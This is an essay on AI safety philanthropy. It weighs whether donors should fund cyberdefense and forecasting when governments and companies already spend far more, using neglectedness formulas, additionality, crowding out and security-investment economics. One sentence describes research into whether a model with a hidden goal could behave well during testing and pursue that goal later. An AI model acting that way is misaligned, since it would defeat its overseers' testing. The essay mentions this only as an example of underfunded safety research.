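# The Neglectedness Objection to Funding Cyberdefense and Forecasting as AI Safety

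## What neglectedness means and how cyberdefense and forecasting came to count as AI safety

Neglectedness measures how few resources already go towards a problem. Charitable funders use it, alongside the size of the problem, to estimate how much good an extra dollar would do. The more money a problem has received, the more likely it is that someone has already funded the best projects.

Neglectedness complicates decisions in safety philanthropy, which is giving aimed mainly at reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Suppose a grantmaker at a safety foundation receives two proposals. One team wants to train a machine learning system that detects intruders on hospital networks. Another wants to build a system that assigns probabilities to geopolitical events, so that anyone can score its forecasts against what happens. Both teams are capable, and both projects would probably work. But governments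 and companies already spend far more on cyberdefense and forecasting than the foundation could. The grantmaker has to decide whether to fund these teams anyway or whether the money would do more elsewhere.

The grantmaker faces this question only because some AI safety researchers put both fields on their own agenda.

### How the two fields joined the agenda

Earlier lists of AI safety problems focused more closely on the AI system itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) used an imaginary household cleaning robot to illustrate the accidents a badly designed system might cause. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) took a broader view and divided the field into four areas. Robustness is a model's ability to withstand attackers and highly unusual events. Monitoring means detecting misuse and hidden behaviour. Alignment means building models that pursue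 human values, which are hard to specify. The fourth area, first called "external safety" and then "systemic safety", concerns the setting in which people use AI, including computer security and the quality of institutional decisions.

A footnote in the paper illustrates the division with a wet floor. Monitoring is like a warning sign that keeps people off the floor. Robustness is like the resilience of young adults, who are hurt less by a fall than the elderly. Systemic safety is like a fan that dries the floor.

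Hendrycks and colleagues gave two reasons for including cybersecurity. The first was that machine learning systems run alongside ordinary software, so an attacker who breaks that software can take over a well-behaved model or steal one that should stay on a secure machine. The second was that machine learning may make attacks easier. Hacking took specialised skill in 2021, and a model tuned for the job could lower that barrier for people who want to bring down a power grid. They worried that attackers might gain an advantage over defenders, as attackers of machine learning systems already had by a large margin. They asked researchers to keep to clearly defensive work: detecting intruders and disguised malware, predicting the next phase of an attack, and finding and patching weak code. They admitted that the severity of the risk was speculative and remarked that there was "very little research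 on deep learning for cybersecurity".

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues for forecasting on the grounds that failing institutions can make reliable technology dangerous. Nuclear weapons were dependable machines during the Cold War, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence produced several close calls. A reliable AI system in the hands of a confused government could be dangerous in the same way. The paper therefore proposes tools for political leaders and military command centres, under the heading of informed decision-making. Some would forecast events over the coming months or years, and others would raise "crucial considerations", meaning risks and questions that the people in charge had not thought of. A model might take in more information than a human forecaster, work faster and stay nonpartisan. Researchers could test it on historical events by giving it only data from before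 those events. The paper also calls this approach speculative and warns that leaders might rely on such a tool too much or take more risks because they had it.

Hendrycks was more candid about strategy in comments published in the *Alignment Newsletter*. He wanted over a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety, and he thought an agenda devoted only to artificial general intelligence would never recruit them. The paper therefore avoided that phrase and left the danger of human extinction implicit, but he stated it explicitly in the comments. He said that software holes could let powerful models proliferate, which might be worse than the spread of nuclear weapons, and that better forecasts could keep leaders from governing advanced systems by gut reaction in a crisis. He suggested that readers who worried mostly about governance and global turbulence could treat the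 whole area as technical research on those risks.

Other writers took up the scheme. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the four areas with the 2016 list and notes that their scope is much wider. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the same four headings and describes systemic safety in terms of traditional software security, as a way to run AI systems in secure environments.

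### The ratings of 2021 and 2022

An appendix to the 2021 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues rates twelve research problems from one to three dots on importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress researchers can expect). For neglectedness, one dot means that the problem is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences. Two dots mean that it receives some attention at leading machine learning conferences, or that adjacent problems are hardly neglected. Three dots mean that those conferences consistently publish few related papers.

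Machine learning for cybersecurity got three dots. Only two other problems did, both of them in alignment. Informed decision-making, which includes forecasting, got two.

This scale is based on the number of papers at one family of conferences, not on spending, so a field could employ thousands of people, spend billions and still be rated three dots. Security researchers have their own conferences. One work in the paper's bibliography, on using neural networks to recognise functions in compiled programs, appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2015. A security company that trains a malware detector may publish nothing, and an intelligence agency is even less likely to publish.

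The choice made sense for the paper's intended readers, who were researchers. A researcher who picks a popular topic risks seeing someone else publish first, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave that risk as a reason to consider neglectedness. A donor worries instead that someone else would have paid for the work. The rating was never meant to assess that, so it is the wrong tool for a donor. Hendrycks and colleagues also called their table a rough sketch. They pointed out that a problem with plenty of attention overall can have neglected parts, and that neglected problems would quickly become overcrowded if everybody followed the ratings.

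In 2022 Hendrycks co-wrote a follow-up post, the fifth in a sequence on what he called Pragmatic AI Safety. It covers many of the same topics as the 2021 paper, for readers already concerned with existential risk. The table lists the ratings from both.

| Problem | Year | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for cybersecurity | 2021 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for cyberdefense | 2022 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
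| Informed decision-making | 2021 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Machine learning for improving epistemics | 2022 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The later post places forecasting under "improving epistemics", and forecasting's neglectedness rating is the only rating that changed. Each top rating has a single line of support. Cyberdefense received its rating because security researchers were short of computing power, and forecasting received its rating because few people cared about superforecasting (the practice of forecasters with exceptional records), let alone machine learning for it. The only current forecasting research the post mentions is its authors' own work on benchmarks for geopolitical events.

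The line about computing power is an odd reason for a top score, because a field can lack one input and have plenty of everything else. If academics cannot afford the processors they need, that may be an excellent reason to buy them some, but it is little evidence of how much others spend on cyberdefense. The post also applies its standard inconsistently. Transparency research, which tries to make the workings of a model intelligible, got the lowest neglectedness score because many stakeholders funded it heavily, and the post cites tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Three dots for cyberdefense would be hard to justify by that standard.

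Both sets of ratings reflect how a handful of authors saw the research of 2021 and 2022. They explain how people who work on AI safety came to see cyberdefense and forecasting as neglected, but they are poor evidence of where funding is scarce today.

### The formula behind the word

Donors who speak of neglectedness usually have a particular framework in mind. The version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers-advice nonprofit, breaks the value of an extra dollar into three ratios:

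- **Scale** (or importance) = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Solvability** (or tractability) = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the intermediate quantities and leaves good done ÷ extra dollar. This is marginal value, the good that the next dollar does, as distinct from the average good done per dollar already spent.

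If one field receives $100 million a year and another receives $10 billion, an extra $1 million raises the smaller budget by 1 percent and the larger by 0.01 percent. If the two problems match in scale and solvability, the extra money does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a tenfold difference, so the smaller field would get 6 for neglectedness and the larger would get 2. Its staff begin to feel reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another when their total scores differ by roughly four points.

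Cotton-Barratt (2016), in a talk that compared doing good to mining for gold, presented the same identity with derivatives. Write V for value, S for the share of the problem solved and R for the resources already committed:

dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (dS ÷ (dR/R)) × (1/R)

The last factor is one divided by the money already in the field. Cotton-Barratt prefers to call it "uncrowdedness", because people also use "neglected" to mean that an area deserves more resources. Cyberdefense could be neglected in that sense but not be uncrowded, because the world could be spending too little on computer security even though existing budgets are large. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes how much the world should spend on a problem in total from how much good extra spending does now. The objection to cyberdefense grants concerns only extra spending, so a person can accept it and still believe that computer security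 is among the most important problems.

The formula is true as a matter of algebra, so drawing a conclusion from it also requires a claim about how returns fall as money accumulates. The usual explanation for falling returns is that people take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt's example is mass vaccination, which was extremely cost-effective until the Gates Foundation paid for much of it, so the best remaining health projects achieve less per dollar. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt reports an argument that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. 80,000 Hours thinks logarithmic returns are the most likely pattern for whole problem areas as well.

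On that assumption, V = k ln R for some constant k, and the next dollar is worth k/R. Every doubling of the budget then brings the same gain, whether from $10 million to $20 million or from $10 billion to $20 billion. An extra dollar is worth a tenth as much in a field with ten times the money, but its value never falls to zero, and a big enough problem can make up the difference.

How neglected cyberdefense or forecasting looks depends on how the field is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that well-chosen narrow problems tend to look more pressing than broad ones, and that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Computer security is crowded, but the narrower field of machine learning tools that patch the software of small hospitals may be nearly empty. The remedy is to use one definition throughout, so a donor who counts only the money spent on hospital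 patching must also count only the good that hospital patching does.

Most commercial spending on cyberdefense is not aimed at catastrophic risk from AI. A bank, for example, buys intrusion detection to protect itself. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and usually leaves it out of the neglectedness score, but it still affects solvability. If companies have already tried most of the promising approaches for their own reasons, doubling the effort aimed at AI risk will solve less of the problem. A defender of cyberdefense grants can therefore move corporate spending from one factor to another, but the product of the factors should come out about the same.

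Low spending on a problem is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. A donor can do useful work on a security problem that companies ignore because the victims cannot pay, but is unlikely to succeed on one they ignore because a dozen teams have tried and failed. Cotton-Barratt allows that even a crowded field may be worth entering for someone with a much better approach than the typical one.

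### Counterfactual impact, additionality and crowding

The formula compares whole fields. A grantmaker has to decide about a single proposal, and for that needs some further terms.

*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. If a foundation pays for a tool that finds flaws in hospital software, and a company would have released an equally good free tool in the same month, the grant's counterfactual impact is close to zero, even if the tool finds many flaws.

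*Additionality* is the share of the work funded by a grant that nobody would have done as soon, or at all, without the grant. If a public agency would have paid for six of the ten question sets in a forecasting benchmark, a grant covering all ten has an additionality of 40 percent.

The idea matters a great deal to development finance institutions, public investors that back private projects in poorer countries, because they too work alongside much larger pools of money. The OECD's *Impact Fund Denmark's additionality assessment framework* describes additionality as essential but among the hardest things to measure, since it requires proof about events that never took place. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, distinguishes a narrow test, which requires a funder to show that the project would not have existed without its support, from a broad test, which requires only that the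 funder made the project better. Suppose a security company would have built its intrusion detector anyway, but released it free to small hospitals only because a foundation paid. The foundation's support meets only the broad test, and the foundation should claim credit only for the free release.

*Crowding out* happens when one funder's money causes others to spend less on the same work. For example, a bank might drop its plan to pay for security repairs to a shared software library once a foundation funds them. The foundation has then in effect paid for whatever the bank does with the savings.

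*Crowding in* happens when one funder's money causes others to spend more on the same work. A small prize might show that a language model can forecast floods, and an insurance company might then pay for a much larger version.

Funders can easily claim that their money crowds in other investment, but this is hard to demonstrate. The Center for Global Development has asked whether development finance institutions add to total investment or merely displace investors who would have paid anyway, and the same doubt applies to grants for cyberdefense. British International Investment, a public investor, has a sensible rule for such cases. According to the OECD's *British International Investment's investor contribution*, its staff must provide more evidence when the risk of crowding out is high, and it rejects an investment if its own contribution would be immaterial. By that rule, a cyberdefense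 proposal needs a stronger case than an equally good proposal in a field with no other funders.

### The objection, premise by premise

Heavy spending by others on cyberdefense and forecasting is not enough to show that a safety donor should stay out, though people often state the objection that way. That spending can leave gaps, and a small grant can change what larger funders do. Someone making the fuller objection has to claim that these gaps and effects are too small to justify the typical grant, and say where the money should go instead.

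1. The more money a field already has, the less good the next dollar does there, other things being equal. *(Empirical: a generalisation about returns, with exceptions.)*
2. Governments and companies already spend heavily on cyberdefense and forecasting. *(Empirical.)*
3. Their spending covers most of the work that a safety philanthropist would fund in those fields, or soon would, so the additionality of a typical grant is low. *(Empirical. Anyone who thinks that large totals hide unfunded work rejects this premise.)*
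4. Grants in those fields do not crowd in other money, or bring it forward, by enough to make up for low additionality. *(Empirical. Anyone who defends small grants as a way to move larger budgets rejects this one.)*
5. Therefore the marginal value of safety philanthropy in cyberdefense and forecasting is low. *(An interim conclusion from premises 1 to 4.)*
6. The next dollar reduces catastrophic risk by more in alignment research than in cyberdefense or forecasting. *(Partly empirical. It also depends on how one weighs different catastrophes against each other.)*
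7. A safety philanthropist should give where the next dollar reduces catastrophic risk the most. *(Not empirical: a claim about what the money is for.)*

**Conclusion:** A safety philanthropist should fund alignment research ahead of cyberdefense and forecasting.

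## The case against: governments and companies already pay for this

People who raise this objection can agree that an attack on a power grid would be a disaster and that AI makes one more likely. The dispute is over who would otherwise pay to prevent it. A utility, its insurer and its government would all lose heavily, so each has reason to spend on defence whatever it thinks about AI safety. They already spend so much that a safety foundation's funding would be a very small share of the total.

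*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument about safety research at AI companies. These companies have commercial reasons to fund safety, because it improves their brand and keeps their models from causing harm that would bring lawsuits or regulation. In the essay's simplified model, a company funds safety until another dollar spent on it would earn no more than it would elsewhere. A donor who funds similar work is then paying for something the company wanted anyway. The essay concludes that such work "usually doesn't shift the equilibria much", while policy advocacy and more ambitious safety research do.

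A little algebra shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a cloud company gains B(T) from a total amount T of bug-hunting in the software it runs, no matter who pays. The company spends s and a donor gives g, so T = s + g. The company raises s until the last dollar of bug-hunting is worth exactly a dollar to it:

B′(s + g) = 1

If returns diminish, only one total, T*, satisfies that condition, so the company spends s = T* − g. If T* is $40 million and a foundation gives $3 million, the company spends $37 million. The grant crowds out the company's spending dollar for dollar, and the amount of bug-hunting stays the same.

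Real companies do not adjust their spending this precisely. They may not notice the grant, or the grant may buy something they would never have bought. But the model probably fits cyberdefense better than AI safety, because a bank or a cloud company knows fairly well what a break-in would cost it.

### How much others spend

The market research firm Gartner (2025) estimated that organisations around the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025, across security software, security services and network security. Two months later, its analysts Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast*, expected $244 billion in 2026 and $322 billion by 2029. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner has since raised the 2026 figure to $247.5 billion and expects $276.1 billion in 2027.

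The United States government budgets separately for military and civilian cyber activities. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) requested $20.5 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). The trade publication MeriTalk reported about $15.1 billion in the military's 2026 budget, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* gives about $14.5 billion for the 2025 request. For civilian agencies, GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* (2026) cites a White House budget office table that lists $12.2 billion for 2027.

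Figures for philanthropy come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list that the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November 2026. Its entries for thirteen funders add up to about $566 million given in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

| Money | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security, worldwide | $213 billion | $247.5 billion | $276.1 billion | Purchases of security software, security services and network security | Gartner; Software Strategies Blog |
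| US military cyber budget | $14.5 billion (request) | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion (request) | Cybersecurity, cyberspace operations (including offence), research and development | Congressional Research Service; MeriTalk; Department of War |
| US civilian cyber budget | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion | $12.2 billion (request) | Cybersecurity at all federal civilian agencies | GovWin IQ |
| Philanthropic AI safety funding | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion (expected) | no figure | Thirteen funders, some of whom also support work on other catastrophic risks | Manifund |

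The rows can't be added together because they overlap. Federal agencies buy security products, and Gartner's total probably includes some of that spending. The first row also combines two forecasts made more than a year apart, so the increase from 2025 to 2026 is not a reliable growth rate.

The military row includes a good deal of spending that is not cyberdefense. Of the $20.5 billion, $7.7 billion is for cyberspace operations, which include attacks on adversaries' networks, and $12.1 billion is for cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service notes that the military totals include classified programmes, so outsiders cannot check how all of the money is spent. The 2027 figures are also requests, not final budgets. FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027* describes the civilian budget proposal as a starting point for negotiation in Congress. For 2026, civilian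 agencies are on course to spend about $800 million more on cybersecurity than the administration first requested, according to GovWin IQ.

The philanthropic row is the least reliable. More than half of the 2026 figure is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is the foundation's allocation for catastrophic risks in general. The Next Web reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. That would leave about $1 billion for all its other causes, so the $1 billion figure is better read as a ceiling on its AI safety grants. Some money is also counted twice, because Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants and has its own entry. On the other hand, Manifund's total omits some contributions, such as computing power that NVIDIA values at $250 million over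 five years.

The $1.85 billion total even includes money for cyberdefense. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, lists cyber-resilience among its priorities. So the total probably overstates what donors give to alignment research, perhaps by a lot.

None of these corrections closes the gap. Worldwide security spending in 2026 is about 134 times the philanthropic total. A $10 million grant, which would be large for most of the funders on the list, equals about 21 minutes of that spending. The Pentagon's 2027 request for cyber research and development alone, which MeriTalk put at $633 million, is more than all thirteen funders together gave in 2025.

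### Why they spend it

This spending looks durable, which strengthens the objection. A bank that lets thieves into its accounts loses money and customers. A cloud company that leaks its clients' data loses those clients, and a defence ministry with poor security may lose secrets or the use of its weapons. Because these institutions bear the losses directly, they have reason to pay for protection without a donor's encouragement.

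Governments and companies also have reason to pay more as the danger grows. Gartner attributes continued growth in security spending to higher defence budgets, rising threats, regulatory pressure and better awareness, especially among small and medium-sized businesses. It expects the use of AI by attackers and by companies' own staff to remain a key driver. The American military request for 2027 is about 36 percent above the 2026 budget.

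This is a problem for the original case for treating cyberdefense as AI safety work. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2021 that machine learning might make cyberattacks easier. If they were right, banks now have a stronger reason to buy better defences, so the same risk that makes the problem more serious also attracts money from outside the AI safety field.

Some safety research has no such customers. One example is research on whether a model with a hidden goal could behave well throughout testing and pursue that goal later. The answer might matter to almost everyone, but no bank can protect its own deposits by paying for it. AI companies fund some of this work, and the only other funders are a few governments and donors.

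The list of donors is short. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 percent of Manifund's total for 2025 and 54 percent of the total for 2026. In a version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* posted on LessWrong, the compiler wrote that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety remains underfunded for the size of the risk, and points out that philanthropy for climate mitigation came to roughly $9–15 billion in 2023. Coefficient has an interest in saying this because it wants other donors to join it, but a field in which one foundation supplies more than half the donated money is short of donors.

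The objection applies less clearly to forecasting than to cyberdefense. Trading firms and insurers pay for good predictions because they profit from them. A forecast of whether two nuclear powers will misread each other during a crisis has fewer customers, though the governments concerned should be among them.

### What the totals imply about the next dollar

If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours expects for whole problem areas, the next dollar is worth w/R, where w is a field's importance and R is the money it receives each year. Suppose that cyberdefense is 100 times as important as alignment research and receives 500 times as much money. If alignment has importance w and spending R, then

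- the next dollar in alignment is worth w/R
- the next dollar in cyberdefense is worth 100w/500R, or one fifth of w/R

Cyberdefense receives 500 times as much spending as alignment, so it would have to be more than 500 times as important to be the better use of a donation. A donor who thinks it is far more important, but by less than that factor, should still give to alignment.

The factor of 100 is made up for the example, but readers can compare the factor of 500 with the table. If the whole philanthropic total for 2026 counted as alignment money, the ratio would be 134, and a dollar for cyberdefense would do about three quarters as much good as a dollar for alignment, which is too close to a tie for a sensible donor to rely on the difference. If only a quarter of the total went to alignment, the ratio would be about 535, and the original answer of one fifth would be about right. Counting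 the money AI companies spend on alignment would lower the ratio again.

The ratio is also falling fast. It was about 376 with the 2025 figures, again counting all safety philanthropy as alignment money. Security spending has grown since then, but expected safety philanthropy has more than tripled, so the next dollar of that philanthropy is worth less than a third as much.

AI safety may receive far more money in future. The post *AI safety philanthropic capital* models giving from two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, and giving from both jumps in 2028. One result is $6.84 billion a year for AI safety in the strict sense, though the post acknowledges that this depends heavily on when the owners can sell, how much they then give away and which causes they choose. If giving reached roughly that level, and worldwide security spending reached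 the $322 billion that Upadhyay and colleagues expect by 2029, the ratio of security spending to AI safety spending would fall to about 47. With importance still at 100 to 1, the next dollar would then do about twice as much good in cyberdefense as in alignment. The argument from diminishing returns favours whichever field has less money relative to its importance, and that need not always be alignment.

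### Three ways a grant can come to nothing

Forethought, a research nonprofit, wants funders to speed up applications of AI that could reduce existential risk. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers particular investments rather than whole fields, and describes how outside forces might cancel the effect of those investments.

First, foundations may have little left to speed up, because "market forces fill many of the best opportunities". A start-up with a promising way to cut banks' losses from fraud can usually find investors. Many of the teams that come to a foundation will therefore be ones that investors rightly rejected, though some will have been rejected by mistake.

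The crowding out in the cloud company example can also happen after a donor steps in. If a foundation pays for an open-source intrusion detector, two companies that planned similar products may drop them, and a year later the world's intrusion detectors may be no better than they would have been without the foundation's money. Forethought adds that crowding out weakens compounding. A funder might hope that early funding will attract users and developers who then improve the tool further, but if the market withdraws equivalent work, progress returns to its old path unless the funder keeps paying.

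The third mechanism is automation. Suppose a foundation spends $5 million on having experts label a large collection of malicious programs, and two years later an AI system can do the same job for $50,000. The foundation has mostly bought access to the labels two years earlier. Whether that was worth $5 million depends on what defenders did with the labels in those two years.

Forethought also describes a related worry that the work may become irrelevant. Deep learning made earlier automated translation tools obsolete, and a security tool designed around today's models could become obsolete too.

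Forethought doesn't think these objections rule out funding, because the market may take a year or two to adjust and a funder can choose applications that the market pays little for or that are slow to automate. But it accepts that very strong and long-lasting boosts will be hard to achieve, which is a considerable concession from an organisation arguing for this kind of funding.

The three mechanisms do not equally support funding alignment instead. The spending figures make the first a serious problem for cyberdefense in particular. The second depends on companies noticing the grant and caring about the same work. But automation would make alignment research cheaper to repeat as well, and a change in how AI systems work could make that research irrelevant too. These last two worries are reasons to doubt the lasting value of a cyberdefense grant, but without further argument they don't favor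 an alignment grant.

### Where the argument is weakest

Inferring a low marginal value from a large spending total requires two assumptions, both open to doubt. The money must already reach, or be about to reach, the work that the donor would fund, and returns must fall smoothly as spending grows.

In the civilian cybersecurity budget for 2027, the Department of Veterans Affairs has requested nearly $1.1 billion and the Social Security Administration $330 million, according to GovWin IQ's breakdown. Most of that presumably protects the agencies' own systems, which does little for a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software. The Department of Homeland Security, with $3.0 billion, has a broader mission through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration's plan for CISA would cut $386 million and 867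 positions, shrink its nationwide force of security advisers and sharply reduce training support for the operators of critical infrastructure. The civilian total would fall by less than 2 percent, so a donor who looked only at the total would miss a large cut in the part most relevant to catastrophic risk.

The military budget has a similar problem. Research and development makes up about 3 percent of the request, and much of the rest pays for things like encryption equipment and the security of weapons systems. Public money sometimes reaches exactly the work that safety researchers had in mind. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, paid teams to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software, but the budget totals alone don't show how often this happens.

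Every well-funded field has parts that receive little money, and some of them don't deserve more, so finding one doesn't by itself answer the objection. In the example above, a dollar spent on cyberdefense as a whole does one fifth as much good as a dollar spent on alignment. Now take a part of cyberdefense that receives 1 percent of the field's money. If it also accounts for 1 percent of the field's importance, the next dollar there still does one fifth as much good as in alignment. If it accounts for 10 percent of the importance, the next dollar does twice as much good as in alignment. The break-even point is 5 percent, so in this example a part's share of the importance has to be more than five times its share of the money. Some parts may well meet this condition, but a defender of such a grant has to argue for it case by case.

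Smooth, logarithmic returns are the other assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. Suppose instead that marginal value falls as w/Rᵉ, where e measures how quickly returns diminish. The logarithmic case is e = 1. With importance still at 100 to 1 and spending at 500 to 1:

| How quickly returns diminish (e) | Value of the next dollar in cyberdefense, relative to alignment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 4.5 times as much |
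| 0.74 | about the same |
| 1 (logarithmic) | one fifth |
| 1.5 | less than one hundredth |

We can't tell from the budgets which row is correct. The logarithm is a reasonable guess when a donor knows little about a broad field, but a grantmaker evaluating a particular proposal usually knows more. Individual projects can also have thresholds. A tool that repairs software automatically may be useless while it breaks one program in ten and extremely useful once it breaks only one in ten thousand, so the last million dollars of development could be worth more than all the earlier spending.

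Funders tend to take the best opportunities first, but each has its own idea of what is best, so a crowded field may still contain good opportunities for a safety donor. A bank ranks security projects by how much they save the bank, and a ministry ranks them by what they do for its own networks and operations. A safety donor would rank highest the projects that do most to prevent a catastrophe, which may not be the ones the bank or the ministry would choose. If no single buyer would lose enough from that catastrophe to pay for preventing it, the donor's first choice could go unfunded despite spending of $247.5 billion a year.

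## The case for funding what governments and companies leave out

When criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital pays to restore them and perhaps to settle lawsuits. But patients also wait longer for operations, and neighbouring hospitals take in ambulances they had not planned for. The manager who sets the hospital's security budget has a strong financial reason to consider its own bills, but much less financial reason to consider the harm to patients and other hospitals.

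Defenders of cyberdefense and forecasting grants can accept the spending totals and still argue that existing money doesn't cover most of what a safety philanthropist would fund, because perhaps nobody is paying for protection that mainly benefits outsiders.

### What a company spends to protect itself

Economists have a standard model of how much a company should spend on computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company that wants to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their model needs three quantities besides z, the amount the company spends on extra security:

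- L is the potential loss, meaning the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one.
- v is the vulnerability, meaning the probability that an attempt succeeds if the company spends nothing extra.
- S(z, v) is the probability that an attempt succeeds once the company has spent z.

The company wants to maximise

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

which is the reduction in its expected loss minus the cost of achieving it. Like the cloud company paying for bug-hunting, it should stop when the last dollar prevents exactly a dollar of expected loss.

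One simple form for the breach probability is v/(az + 1), where a measures how productive the spending is. Take v = 0.5 and a = one per million dollars. The first million dollars then cuts the chance of a breach from 50 percent to 25 percent, and the second million cuts it only to about 17 percent. If the potential loss is $10 million, the best level of spending, in millions of dollars, is

z* = (√(vaL) − 1)/a = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.24

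The company spends $1.24 million and accepts a 22 percent chance that an attack will succeed. This is the right choice for the company, because any further dollar would save it less than a dollar.

That $1.24 million is just under a quarter of the $5 million the company could expect to lose with no extra security. When the breach probability has this form, a company should never spend more than a quarter of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb also proved that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37 percent, for two broader families of breach function, v/(az + 1)ᵇ with b at least 1, and v raised to the power az + 1.

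*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extended the limit to every breach function that is log-convex, which means that each successive dollar removes the same or a smaller percentage of the remaining risk. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov with an independent proof. Log-convexity is a fairly natural assumption, because it roughly holds if a company can choose among independent protections, each of which stops a fixed share of attacks, and buys the best value first.

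To prove the bound, let Q be the expected loss that remains when the company stops spending. At that point, one more dollar removes one dollar of expected loss, which is a fraction 1/Q of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so the original expected loss vL must have been at least Q × e^(z*/Q). If u = z*/Q, then z* is at most vL × u × e^(−u). Since u × e^(−u) is never greater than 1/e, z* is at most vL/e.

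The limit assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes, and that it already has some security in place, so extra protection has no start-up cost. A clinic with no security staff fails the second condition, and if the start-up cost is high enough, its best choice is to spend nothing. The model also covers a single decision made at one moment. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, point out that real attacks come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a new weakness, and their model lets the company adjust its spending as attacks arrive.

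Gordon and Loeb set another limit on their model that matters more to a safety philanthropist. They did not intend it for national or public assets, or for catastrophic losses, because nobody is risk-neutral about a catastrophe. The model therefore does not imply that the world should spend at most 37 percent of the expected loss on preventing an attack that takes down a continent's power supply. It is useful here only for comparing what a company would choose for itself with what would be best for everyone its decision affects.

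### Adding the losses of outsiders

Gordon and Loeb later made that comparison themselves, with two colleagues, in a project for the US Department of Homeland Security. Their 2015 paper, *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, extended the model to include externalities, which are losses that a breach causes to people outside the company.

In the example, suppose a breach costs the company $10 million and its customers, suppliers and neighbours another $90 million. The best level of spending for everyone together is now √50 − 1, or about $6.07 million.

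| | The company counts only its own loss | Everyone's losses count |
|---|---|---|
| Potential loss counted | $10 million | $100 million |
| Best level of spending | $1.24 million | $6.07 million |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 22% | 7% |
| Expected loss to the company | $2.2 million | $0.7 million |
| Expected loss to others | $20.1 million | $6.4 million |

The extra $4.83 million of spending prevents $15.3 million of expected losses, most of which would fall on people outside the company. At the point where the company stops spending, another dollar would save it one dollar and save everyone else nine dollars.

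The senior executives whom Gordon and colleagues interviewed gave little, if any, consideration to externalities when they decided how much to invest, which suggests that companies do behave like the one in the left-hand column. In the project's case studies of Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, companies raised their security spending sharply after a major breach, and the breach usually had no significant long-term effect on their financial performance. This evidence is more than a decade old, and regulation and insurance may have changed the incentives since. Still, a company that recovers fully from a breach has limited reason to pay to prevent the next one, however much its customers suffered.

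Executives also ranked the public incentives that would persuade them to spend more, putting cost sharing, direct grants and tax breaks highest. A donor has reason to be a little wary of that ranking, since it came from the people who would receive the money.

Outside losses don't always mean that companies spend too little. Courts can make a careless company compensate the people it harmed, which turns some outside losses into private ones. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) uses legal cases to estimate how far this happens. It also extends the model to attacks that one company's defences divert onto another. If a bank's new firewall only sends thieves to another bank, the first bank may be spending too much from everyone else's point of view. A donor would help outsiders more by paying to fix a weakness in software that both banks use.

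### Shared risks and shared software

Sometimes a company's safety depends on other companies' precautions. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied such cases, beginning with airlines, in *Interdependent Security*. They showed that identical companies can often settle into either of two stable outcomes, one where all of them invest in protection and one where none do. A hospital that shares a network with ten careless clinics gains little from securing its own machines, because an intruder can get in through any clinic. Each clinic can reason the same way about the others.

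Users of shared software have the opposite incentive, to let somebody else do the work. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* treats a system's reliability as a public good, meaning everyone who uses the system benefits whether or not they helped. If reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the user with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the rest contribute nothing. Adding identical users makes the software more valuable to society, so the best amount of effort rises, but the amount users supply stays the same.

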